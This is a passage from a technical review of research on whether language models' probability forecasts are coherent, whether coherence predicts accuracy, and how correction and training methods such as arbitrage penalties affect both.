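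A real belief shouldn't depend on how someone plans to score it, either. When Yamin and colleagues announced a scoring rule in advance, GPT-5's probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Llama's changed more than twice as much. The evidence for a stable belief is therefore much stronger for GPT-5 than for Llama. But every model's answers shifted more when the prompt included an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, and irrelevant remarks about coffee or a phone battery made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

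Yamin and colleagues also checked the rule about cases, using one of the patient's details to define the cases. The models typically broke the rule by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose probabilities best matched their decisions did not reliably follow it more closely. A model's probabilities can therefore predict its decisions fairly well and still be inconsistent with each other.

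### Do models revise their probabilities correctly?

A belief should also respond to evidence. Bayes' rule determines by how much, and it is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first possibility ÷ its probability under the second).

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with token probabilities. In one example, the text "My favourite author is" could continue with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers measured the model's odds between the two names before and after inserting the remark "I prefer reading social observers". They also measured how likely the model was to produce that remark after each author's name. Under Bayes' theorem, those two probabilities determine how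 far the odds should have moved.

Over 6,460 such cases, every model's probabilities tended to move in the right direction but not far enough. Those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model moved about 46% as far as they should have on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model starts with even odds and is given evidence eight times as likely under Austen as under Shakespeare, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Austen from 50% to 89%, but a model that moves 46% as far reaches only 72%. Some of this shortfall may be an artefact, since random errors in the measured probabilities of the evidence would also make the models appear to move too little.

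Imran and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between the changes it made and the changes Bayes' rule required, and this score rose steadily with model size. The best score was about 0.74, and even the best models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. A high correlation doesn't guarantee coherence. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation of 1 and would still break Bayes' rule every time.

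This difference in scoring may explain why Fluri and colleagues, who measured the size of the errors, saw so little progress on Bayes' rule from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that had not been trained as chatbots, so their results may not carry over to current assistants. They also note that the probability of a piece of text may not be a good measure of belief, the same problem as with the story about the die.

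Chatbots improved quickly when they could write out their reasoning. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compared several versions of ChatGPT with people on the simple task of judging which of two possibilities the evidence favoured. GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 did about as well, and GPT-4o did better. The written answers explain these differences, because GPT-3.5 mostly didn't use Bayesian reasoning, GPT-4 used it but made arithmetic errors, and GPT-4o used it and got the arithmetic right.

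Such tasks provide the probabilities that the calculation needs. A worker who tells a chatbot that their employer has stopped paying its suppliers gives it only the evidence. The model has to estimate how much more often that happens at companies that are about to cut jobs than at other companies. If its estimate changes with the wording of the question, its answer will change too, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

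## Are more coherent forecasters also more accurate?

If coherent forecasters were reliably more accurate, a coherence test could stand in for outcomes that won't be known for years.

Among the models researchers have tested, the more coherent ones tend to be more accurate, but the reason is less clear. Strong models may do better at everything, in which case we would learn little from a coherence test that we couldn't learn from another test of general ability.

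### Ten checks on models from 2024

Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy in 15 forecasters. They built these from nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. Six of the models were used twice, once with an instruction to reason before answering and once without.

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training ended. GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions, such as "A and B" for two existing questions A and B. Combining questions at random would often produce absurd ones, such as what SpaceX would be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grew by 40%, so the researchers had a language model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the highest-rated combinations.

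The forecasters answered each question separately. Their answers had to satisfy ten rules:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Complement | A and "not A" add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
| Implication | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B |
| And–or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than A or than B, and at least A plus B minus 1 |
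| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A and as B, and at most A plus B |
| Separate parts | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" |
| Double conditional | A times "B given A" times "C given A and B" equals "A and B and C" |
| Cases | A equals its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely each case is |

### Profit against a market that moves its prices

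In the measure Andrews and Sarkar use, the gambler bets a limited stake at fixed prices. Paleka and colleagues instead treat each probability as the opening price of a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy or sell but raises the price as others buy and lowers it as they sell.

Their market maker uses logarithmic prices. A gambler who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. One of these is always a loss, so a gambler can't guarantee a profit on a single event. A gambler may be able to guarantee one by betting on several related events, and the largest guaranteed profit is the measure of incoherence.

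For an event with probability *p* and a complement with probability *q*, the sure profit is

−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

If the two probabilities add up to one, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. If a forecaster gives 0.5 and 0.6, the gambler does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55:

| | Gain on the event | Gain on its complement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
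| The event happens | −0.1065 | +0.1166 | 0.010 |
| The event doesn't happen | +0.0962 | −0.0861 | 0.010 |

This measure gives little weight to small errors. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.51 add up to 0.01 too much, and estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.1 too much. The first error is a tenth the size of the second, but the profit is only a hundredth as large. Errors near 0 and 1 get more weight. The earlier pair of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of one by 0.1, but it gives a profit of 0.057, nearly six times that of 0.5 and 0.6.

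Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, so estimates of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its complement just fail. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, violated the complement rule in 58% of the platform pairs and 52% of the news pairs. It failed the paraphrase check about as often. Its best results were on "implication" and "and", where it failed 18% to 27% of the time. Those two rules only set limits on the probabilities, so estimates can be further off without violating them.

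These rates are out of date. A year later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, found that most models understood how the probabilities of mutually exclusive or nested outcomes must relate. A check that nearly every model passes can't help predict which model is more accurate.

### Which checks go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecasters' average sure profit and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the result for a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

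| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Separate parts | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
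| Cases | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best overall. The complement check is the easiest to run, but it had a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other, so it is a poor guide to accuracy.

Estimates close to 50% may explain part of this pattern. A model that gives them because it lacks relevant knowledge will pass most of the checks but get a poor Brier score, which weakens or even reverses the correlation. It will fail the conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that such a model fails are also the three with the highest correlations. This doesn't explain every result, since "separate parts" had a correlation of only 0.20 on the platform questions.

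Paleka and colleagues also used a measure that allows for noise. It compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who estimates each probability by simulating the event many times and counting how often it happens. With this measure, the overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

### Could general ability explain the correlation?

The correlation was computed from at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by always answering 50%. They did this because forecasters that are bad at everything would have inflated the correlation. But with 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.87. The true uncertainty is larger, because GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt and GPT-4o without one are hardly independent forecasters.

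The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations, one for each combination of ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions. But the other three correlations for the same check lie between 0.69 and 0.87, so the high value is not just due to chance.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge rather than forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only slightly lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for the overall coherence score.

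If general knowledge, as MMLU measures it, were the only thing connecting coherence with accuracy, their correlation would equal the correlation of coherence with knowledge times the correlation of accuracy with knowledge. On the platform questions, accuracy has a correlation of 0.55 with knowledge. The correlation of coherence with knowledge can't exceed 1, so the correlation between coherence and accuracy could be at most 0.55.

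The overall 0.62 is so close to that limit that, with 14 forecasters, it is inconclusive. The 0.92 for the conditional check is well above the limit, which suggests that this check measures something relevant to forecasting that MMLU doesn't. That could still be general ability, which a knowledge test measures imperfectly. Paleka and colleagues also had only approximate MMLU scores for some of their forecasters, which would tend to lower the 0.55.

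### Three claims that people run together

Someone choosing between models wants to know whether more coherent models are usually more accurate. Someone already using a model wants to know whether its coherent answers are more accurate than its incoherent ones. A developer wants to know whether making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

These questions can have different answers. For example, pupils with neat handwriting may get better marks in mathematics because careful pupils do both well, but handwriting lessons wouldn't improve their mathematics marks.

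Most of the evidence suggests that coherent models are more accurate than incoherent ones. Besides the 2024 results, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score across 15 models. FutureSearch found a rank correlation of 0.85 across nine forecasting agents, using a measure of incoherence that also counts forecasts that are implausible together but not contradictory. Potash's figures for seven models also give a correlation of about 0.85. None of these studies adjusted for general ability.

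Some of the correlation is unavoidable because incoherence itself reduces accuracy. The least coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's study, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.1994. By the inequality for squared errors, moving to the nearest coherent estimates would lower its total squared error by at least 0.1994², or about 0.04, on an average stock-day. Averaged over 14 estimates, that would lower its Brier score by about 0.003. This guaranteed reduction is small compared with the 0.019 difference between the best and worst models' Brier scores, but the actual reduction could be several times larger if many of the 14 estimates were off.

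**Within one model, coherent answers are more accurate.** The main evidence is Potash's finding that larger coherence gaps go with larger errors in every model. Differences in general ability can't explain this, because the comparison is within each model. A hard question may make a model both incoherent and wrong, which can explain the link. Incoherence would still be a useful warning sign in that case, though much of the link may follow from arithmetic alone.

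Testing whether greater coherence improves accuracy requires an experiment that changes coherence, and the results so far are mixed. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, the forecasts followed those rules better but were not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to reconcile related forecasts, and both coherence and accuracy improved. When they used a language model without this training, the forecasts became fully consistent, but the Brier score got 4% worse. Matta and colleagues claim that coherence and accuracy are independent, but their experiments only partly support this.

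### How to control for general ability

A better test of the claim about models would measure three things in each one: coherence, forecasting accuracy and general ability. Researchers could then calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely coherence and accuracy would go together among models of equal ability:

partial correlation = (*r*ca − *r*cg × *r*ag) / √((1 − *r*cg²)(1 − *r*ag²)).

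Here *r*ca is the correlation between coherence and accuracy, *r*cg is the correlation between coherence and general ability, and *r*ag is the correlation between accuracy and general ability. For the platform questions in the 2024 study, *r*ca is 0.62 and *r*ag is 0.55. Paleka and colleagues don't report *r*cg. If it were 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.18/0.50, or 0.36.

Researchers would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and more if many of the models came from the same families. They would also need to run each model's ability test with the same reasoning settings as its forecasts.

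Another approach is to keep the model fixed and change something that affects its coherence but not its knowledge. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, a user's irrelevant remark could make GPT-OSS-120B about ten times less coherent. The model had the same information about the shares in both cases, and the outcomes are available. Comparing its Brier scores with and without the remark would therefore show how much accuracy changes with coherence when ability stays the same.

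Whichever design they choose, researchers should score coherence and accuracy on different questions. If they use the same answers for both, random errors in those answers will worsen both scores, even if coherence and accuracy are otherwise unrelated. Researchers who study people have already had to deal with this problem.

### Coherence and accuracy in poker players

For a long time, psychologists found little connection between coherence and accuracy in people. In one study, doctors with more expertise gave more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones. Berg and colleagues found no correlation between the two in their study of 125 economists.

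In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) designed a more sensitive experiment around Texas hold'em, a poker game in which the dealer turns up three cards that all the players share. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, these cards would fit each of nine descriptions. The descriptions were in three groups of three, and exactly one description in each group fits any given deal. For example, the cards can all be of the same suit (about 5% of deals), of two suits (55%) or of three (40%). Participants had a minute per question, to discourage them from calculating the answer or looking it up.

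A person's incoherence was the amount by which three such estimates missed a total of 1,000, and their inaccuracy was the estimates' total distance from the true numbers. Participants also answered nine equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn, which brought the total to six groups of estimates. The researchers could therefore measure coherence on one group and accuracy on another, in 30 possible combinations.

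| | Participants | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People who had never played poker | 45 | 25 |
| Occasional players | 37 | 16 |
| Members of a forum for professional players | 186 | 27 |

None of the 90 correlations was significantly negative. The forum members were also both more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups.

Experience with poker doesn't seem to explain the correlation. It appeared among people who had never played, and it hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how often people had played in the past year or how well they understood gambling odds. The forum members did just as well with the balls as with the cards.

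Zhu and colleagues think that mental capacity or motivation is a more likely cause. Superforecasters, for example, have above-average intelligence scores and do better than other forecasters on tests of coherence. If that is right, people have the same confound as language models, since one underlying ability makes some people both more coherent and more accurate.

### Why earlier studies may have missed the link

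Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian sampler to explain how one ability could make people both more coherent and more accurate. In this model, people estimate a probability by imagining examples and then pull the result towards 50%. Zhu and colleagues assumed that some people imagine one example and others ten.

People who imagine one example give an average estimate of 0.35 for an event with a true probability of 0.05, while people who imagine ten give 0.125. Their estimates for three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, add up to 1.33 on average with one example and 1.08 with ten. People who imagine more examples are therefore both more accurate and more coherent.

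The researchers then simulated the study of 125 economists with the same assumptions. The simulated correlation between coherence and accuracy was only 0.086, and a study of that size had only a 21% chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take more than 1,000 economists, so finding no correlation in the original study is weak evidence that none exists.

They also re-examined a 1994 study in which 35 students forecast matches at a snooker championship. The study had found positive correlations between coherence and accuracy, but two of its three measures of coherence would have produced a positive correlation even if the students had answered at random. The third measure didn't have this flaw, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.39.

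These simulations show that the sampler can account for the human results, but not that it is the right explanation. The sampler also fits current language models poorly, so their coherence and accuracy may be correlated for a different reason.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

If coherence is a sign of knowledge, a group forecast should improve when more coherent members are given more weight. This weighting is useful in practice because it requires only answers to a few related questions, not a record of past forecasts.

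*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) presented a way to pool the forecasts of people who are incoherent or skip some questions. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to the people who seemed more credible made the pooled forecasts significantly more accurate than weighting everyone equally.

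*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) tested the idea on general knowledge. Fifty-eight students estimated the probability of each of four related statements on 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

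Suppose one student gives 0.9 for Armstrong, 0.1 for Aldrin and 1.0 for either. These estimates are coherent because the first two add up to the third. Another student gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which are incoherent. The nearest coherent estimates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17.

One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−βd), where d is this distance and a larger β lowers an incoherent person's weight more. With β = 10, the coherent student has a weight of 1 and the incoherent one a weight of 0.18. The pooled probability for Armstrong is then (1 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.4)/1.18, or 0.82. An unweighted average of the same coherent estimates would give 0.65.

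In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers using simulated groups of up to 100 people. Weighting the answers by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with an unweighted average. The reduction was as large as 38.0% when they tried the method on 2,858 people's answers to a puzzle about two species of turtle, which gave participants enough information to calculate every answer with Bayes' rule.

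Collins and colleagues think weighting works for different reasons in the two tasks. In the turtle puzzle, following the rules of probability is how you get the right answer, so coherence causes accuracy. In the moon landing task, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the answer. Someone who is sure it was Armstrong will give probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, which are coherent even if that person has never thought about the rules of probability.

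### When coherence stops being a sign of knowledge

About half the students judged the four statements on a topic one after another. The rest went through all the other topics before returning to the same one. Weighting by coherence helped more when the related statements were far apart. A student who sees them together can make the probabilities add up without knowing anything about the topic, but this is much harder when the statements are 60 questions apart.

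Language models may behave similarly. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent, although it presumably knew no more about the shares than before. Coherence is therefore probably a better guide to what a model knows when researchers ask the questions in separate conversations.

People who answer 50% to everything are also a problem for coherence weighting. Only four participants in the turtle experiments did this, but they were perfectly coherent and so received a very high weight. With the most severe weighting, some groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four. Karvetski and colleagues had already found that weighting worked better without the complement rule, which such answers satisfy. This may also explain why the complement check performed poorly in the 2024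 study of language models. Overconfident people are a problem too, because someone who is certain it was Aldrin is just as coherent as someone who is certain it was Armstrong.

Collins and colleagues also weighted each person's answer to a question by that person's coherence on other questions, instead of on the same one. On general knowledge, this helped much less, and it hardly helped at all when the related statements came one after another. It worked better in the turtle puzzle, where every question takes the same skill. A student's coherent answers about the moon landing are therefore some reason to trust that student on the moon landing, but little reason to trust them on anything else. If language models are similar, a model's coherence on share returns is weak evidence of its accuracy on someone's chances of losing a job.

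## Can models be made more coherent, and does accuracy follow?

Researchers can make a model's probabilities more coherent by correcting them afterwards, by calculating them differently or by changing how they train the model. Accuracy sometimes improves too, but mostly when the method also adds knowledge about the events.

### Correcting forecasts by logic alone

Paleka and colleagues, who found in 2024 that coherent models tended to be more accurate, also tried to improve forecasts directly. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes logically related ones and gets a model's forecast for each. It then finds the nearest coherent estimates, using the same logarithmic prices as their measure of incoherence, and reports the new estimate for the original question. For example, if the model gives an event 0.5 and its complement 0.6, the 0.6 implies 0.4 for the event, and ArbitrageForecaster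 answers about 0.45.

ArbitrageForecaster's own answers can still be incoherent. Asked about the complement, it starts from the model's 0.6 and writes a new related question, the negation of the complement, which means the same as the original question but which the model may answer differently. If the model answers 0.56, ArbitrageForecaster gives about 0.52 for the complement. Its answers for the original question and the complement then add up to 0.97, closer to 1 than the earlier 1.10. Running the procedure again on its own output helped further, but each extra round requires more questions.

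Correcting forecasts with one check made them more coherent on that check. The gain was largest for complements, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the rule about cases. But the corrections didn't reliably make the forecasts more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

### Why the guaranteed gain is so small

This result is consistent with the proof that the nearest coherent estimates always have a lower total squared error, because the guaranteed gain is usually tiny. If the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to *m* more or less than one, the correction moves each by *m*/2, which improves the average Brier score for the two questions by exactly *m*²/4.

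| Miss from a total of 1 | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.0100 |

On the share questions, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was equivalent to a miss of about 0.004. Correcting a miss of that size improves the Brier score by about four millionths.

The guarantee also applies only to the total error of both estimates, while ArbitrageForecaster reports just one. In the example with 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its complement, if the event happens, the corrected estimate of 0.45 is better than the 0.4 implied by the complement but worse than the direct answer of 0.5.

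The correction works like averaging two forecasters' estimates, so it helps if they are about equally good. If a model answers the original question better than the negation a program wrote, the average may be worse than the model's first answer.

Dragonevskiy applied a similar correction to a small model's answers about 412 factual statements. Reconciling the answers for statements and their negations raised the share of right answers from 53% to 61%, but reconciling the answers for different phrasings of the same statement lowered it from 50% to 47%. The theorem doesn't rule out this drop, because it concerns squared error and not how many answers fall on the right side of 50%.

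### Forecasts that break no rule but are absurd together

FutureSearch reports that leading AI forecasters now rarely fail simple logical checks, so a purely logical correction would change little. But their forecasts can still be implausible when taken together. In the company's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria.

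These forecasts are coherent, because Austria is one of the countries in the first question and its probability, 7%, is no higher than the 8% for the whole group. But together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an almost 88% chance that it invades Austria, which is clearly absurd. A sensible repair would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot.

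FutureSearch had a language model look for and repair such problems in nine agents' forecasts on 1,430 questions. The model worked through the questions in date order so it couldn't use information from later ones. The company then measured how far the repairs moved each agent's forecasts, in average probability points per question. For example, a repair that moves one forecast from 7% to 1% and leaves five others unchanged moves the six forecasts by an average of one point.

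Across all nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less repair tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The repair needed ranged from 0.96 points per question for the agent built on Claude Opus 5, which was the most accurate, to 2.04 points for the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, which was the least accurate.

The repairs improved every agent's Brier score, though only four of the nine improvements were statistically significant. These are six of the results:

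| Agent | Improvement in Brier score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, run with its developer's agent software | 0.0017 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, run with its developer's agent software | 0.0014 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | No |

An improvement of 0.003 is about equal to the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. The repairs left many forecasts unchanged, and the rest improved by 0.0048 on average. A forecaster would gain as much by removing an error of seven percentage points from each of them.

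FutureSearch's repair probably did better than ArbitrageForecaster because it used judgment as well as logic. Logic can show that two forecasts conflict but not which one is wrong, so ArbitrageForecaster has to compromise between them. A reviewer who knows something about European politics can tell that the 7% forecast is the wrong one.

That also makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from coherence. The reviewing model gave a second opinion on the forecasts, and a good one can improve accuracy even when the forecasts are already consistent. The 0.85 figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it more will need more repair and will also tend to be less accurate. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review each forecast without seeing the related ones, and comparing the gains.

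The company is also judging its own product. A reviewer's judgment doesn't always help. When Yuan and colleagues used an untrained language model to reconcile forecasts, the Brier score got worse.

### Dividing confidence among rival answers

A different approach uses incoherence to estimate how overconfident a model is on a particular question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan. It might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They think a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the question contains.

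Their method, called DINCO, has the model produce several rival answers and state its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all of them. Two questions that first received the same confidence can end up far apart:

| | Confidence in the answer | Confidence in two rivals | Total | Confidence after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model knows little about | 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.70 | 2.40 | 0.375 |
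| Question the model knows well | 0.90 | 0.10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If the total is below one, DINCO doesn't change the confidence, because the list may not include the right answer. An alternative that overlaps with the original answer, as "born in May 1990" does with "born in 1990", shouldn't reduce confidence in the original. A second model judges how far the answers contradict or repeat each other, and DINCO gives less weight to those that don't contradict the original.

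Finally, DINCO averages the result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These two quantities measure different things. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, the answer a small model was most likely to produce was also the one it rated highest only 592 times.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured calibration by the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of right answers. DINCO's gap was smaller than the next best method's by 0.099 on trivia questions, 0.092 on harder factual questions and 0.055 on claims in biographies. DINCO also did better with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling did with 100.

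This is a clear case of incoherence helping researchers improve a probability. But the method corrects only the model's confidence, not its answer. It also assumes that the model exaggerates its confidence in all the rival answers by about the same factor. That may be reasonable for possible birth years, but it isn't true of every set of related questions.

### Recovering probabilities from a model's internal states

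If a model has a coherent belief but reports it badly, researchers might be able to find that belief inside the model. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this with Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They asked it about dice so that they could calculate the true probabilities. For example, they asked how likely eight rolls of a ten-sided die are to add up to more than 15.

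Before a model answers, it turns the question into a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a small network to compress this list into a shorter one and then rebuild the original from it. The network also had to produce the long list for the complementary question after changing only the sign of the first number in the short list.

Log-odds work the same way. A probability of 0.8 has log-odds of +1.39, and its complement, 0.2, has log-odds of −1.39. The researchers therefore read the first number as the log-odds of the event. They never showed the network the true probabilities or the ones Gemma stated.

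They then tested the method on 480 new dice questions and their complements. For comparison, they also divided each of Gemma's stated probabilities by the total for its pair.

| | Average miss from a total of 1 | Mean squared error against the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated probabilities, divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Probabilities recovered from internal states | 0.038 | 0.101 |

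The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the ones Gemma stated, but no more accurate. Simple division produced even more coherent probabilities. Gemma may still encode more accurate probabilities than it states, but this method didn't find them.

The result for division is surprising, because the theorem says that the nearest coherent estimates must be closer to the truth. But dividing by the total doesn't generally give the nearest coherent estimates. Consider an event with a true probability of 0.9, where a model gives 0.9 for the event and 0.3 for its complement:

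| | Event | Complement | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| Divided by their total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Nearest coherent estimates | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Division lowers the larger estimate more, which in this case was already right. Moving to the nearest coherent estimates lowers both by the same amount. On the dice questions, that correction would have reduced the mean squared error by at least 0.137²/4, or about 0.005, to 0.088 or less. Two corrections can therefore make the same forecasts equally coherent while one improves accuracy and the other reduces it.

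Gemma's probabilities became more coherent and more accurate when it saw both questions together and could reason before answering. The reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

### Training a model to be coherent

A correction has to be repeated for every new set of questions, whereas training could make the model's own answers more coherent. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. A program would generate a set of outcomes, combine them into events and query the model about each event. The penalty would increase with the profit a gambler could guarantee.

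Penalizing a model for incoherence during training doesn't require known outcomes or human judgments, so a developer could create as many training questions as they wanted, including questions about the distant future. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and also penalizing the model when its answer depends on the wording. A second model could look for new questions on which the first is still incoherent.

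Andrews cites Betz and Richardson (2023), who found that language models became more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. Those models had learned from artificial text, so the result may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

Dragonevskiy tested a penalty like the one Andrews proposes. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, to judge whether factual statements were true. In some runs he added a penalty for the profit a gambler could make by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in Russian and English. In a second experiment he also added a Brier score for statements whose truth he knew.

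| | Training runs | Profit from a statement and its negation | Right answers on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.237 | 55% |
| First experiment: facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86% |
| First experiment: facts and profit penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 83% |
| Second experiment: facts, profit penalty and Brier score | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but, if anything, less coherent. A profit of 0.331 means that the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.66. The penalty removed nearly all of this incoherence.

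Accuracy didn't follow from coherence, though. In the first experiment, the penalty reduced the average share of right answers. Adding the Brier score prevented this drop, but the runs varied too much to distinguish the final 85% from the 83% reached by training on facts alone.

### Safe, empty answers

The averages in the first experiment hide large differences between runs. Two of the four runs with the penalty went well, but in the other two the model's answers became coherent and no longer tracked the truth. Dragonevskiy found that a model could fail this way by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

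A model can easily avoid the penalty for incoherence by answering 0.5 to every question. The probabilities of a statement and its negation then sum to 1, and the answers are the same in Russian and English. Learning which statements are true is much harder and doesn't reduce the penalty any further.

Adding more coherence checks wouldn't ensure accuracy. A model that always answers 0.5 would be incoherent on Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about a share, but it could learn to give each of the four ranges 0.25 and add these numbers for wider ranges. Its answers would then be perfectly coherent but contain no information about the share. Andrews warns against using coherence as the only goal.

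A combined reward also needs a proper scoring rule on questions with known answers. For an event with true probability *p* and a forecast of *q*, the expected loss would be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)² + λ × arbitrage profit,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If every forecast equals the true probability, the second and third terms are both zero. The penalty therefore doesn't give the model a reason to move away from the truth, while the squared error makes empty answers costly.

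In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Using the Brier score without the profit penalty reduced the profit on statements and their negations from 0.282 to 0.118, compared with 0.0015 when he used both. It did not reduce the differences between the Russian and English questions, so the penalty was still needed.

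The balance between the penalty and the Brier score also matters. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a larger model, one run in four fell to 51% on the facts. Reducing the weight on the penalty or increasing the weight on the Brier score avoided this in four further runs, but four runs are too few to show that either setting is reliable.

A combined reward gives less protection on questions that nobody can score yet. Suppose a model has learned from outcomes that a worker has a 12% chance of losing their job within a year. A coherent model must then put the chance of job loss within ten years at 12% or more, but 12%, 50% and 100% all satisfy that rule. Links to questions with known outcomes limit a model's long-range forecasts, but they may leave a wide range of possible answers.

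Developers also need to test the model on checks they didn't use in training, since Paleka and colleagues found that a correction for one check may not help with others. Improvements from training may carry over somewhat better. Dragonevskiy trained his model only on pairs, but it became more coherent on three-step comparisons, such as whether A is larger than C if A is larger than B and B is larger than C.

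### Coherence from training on outcomes

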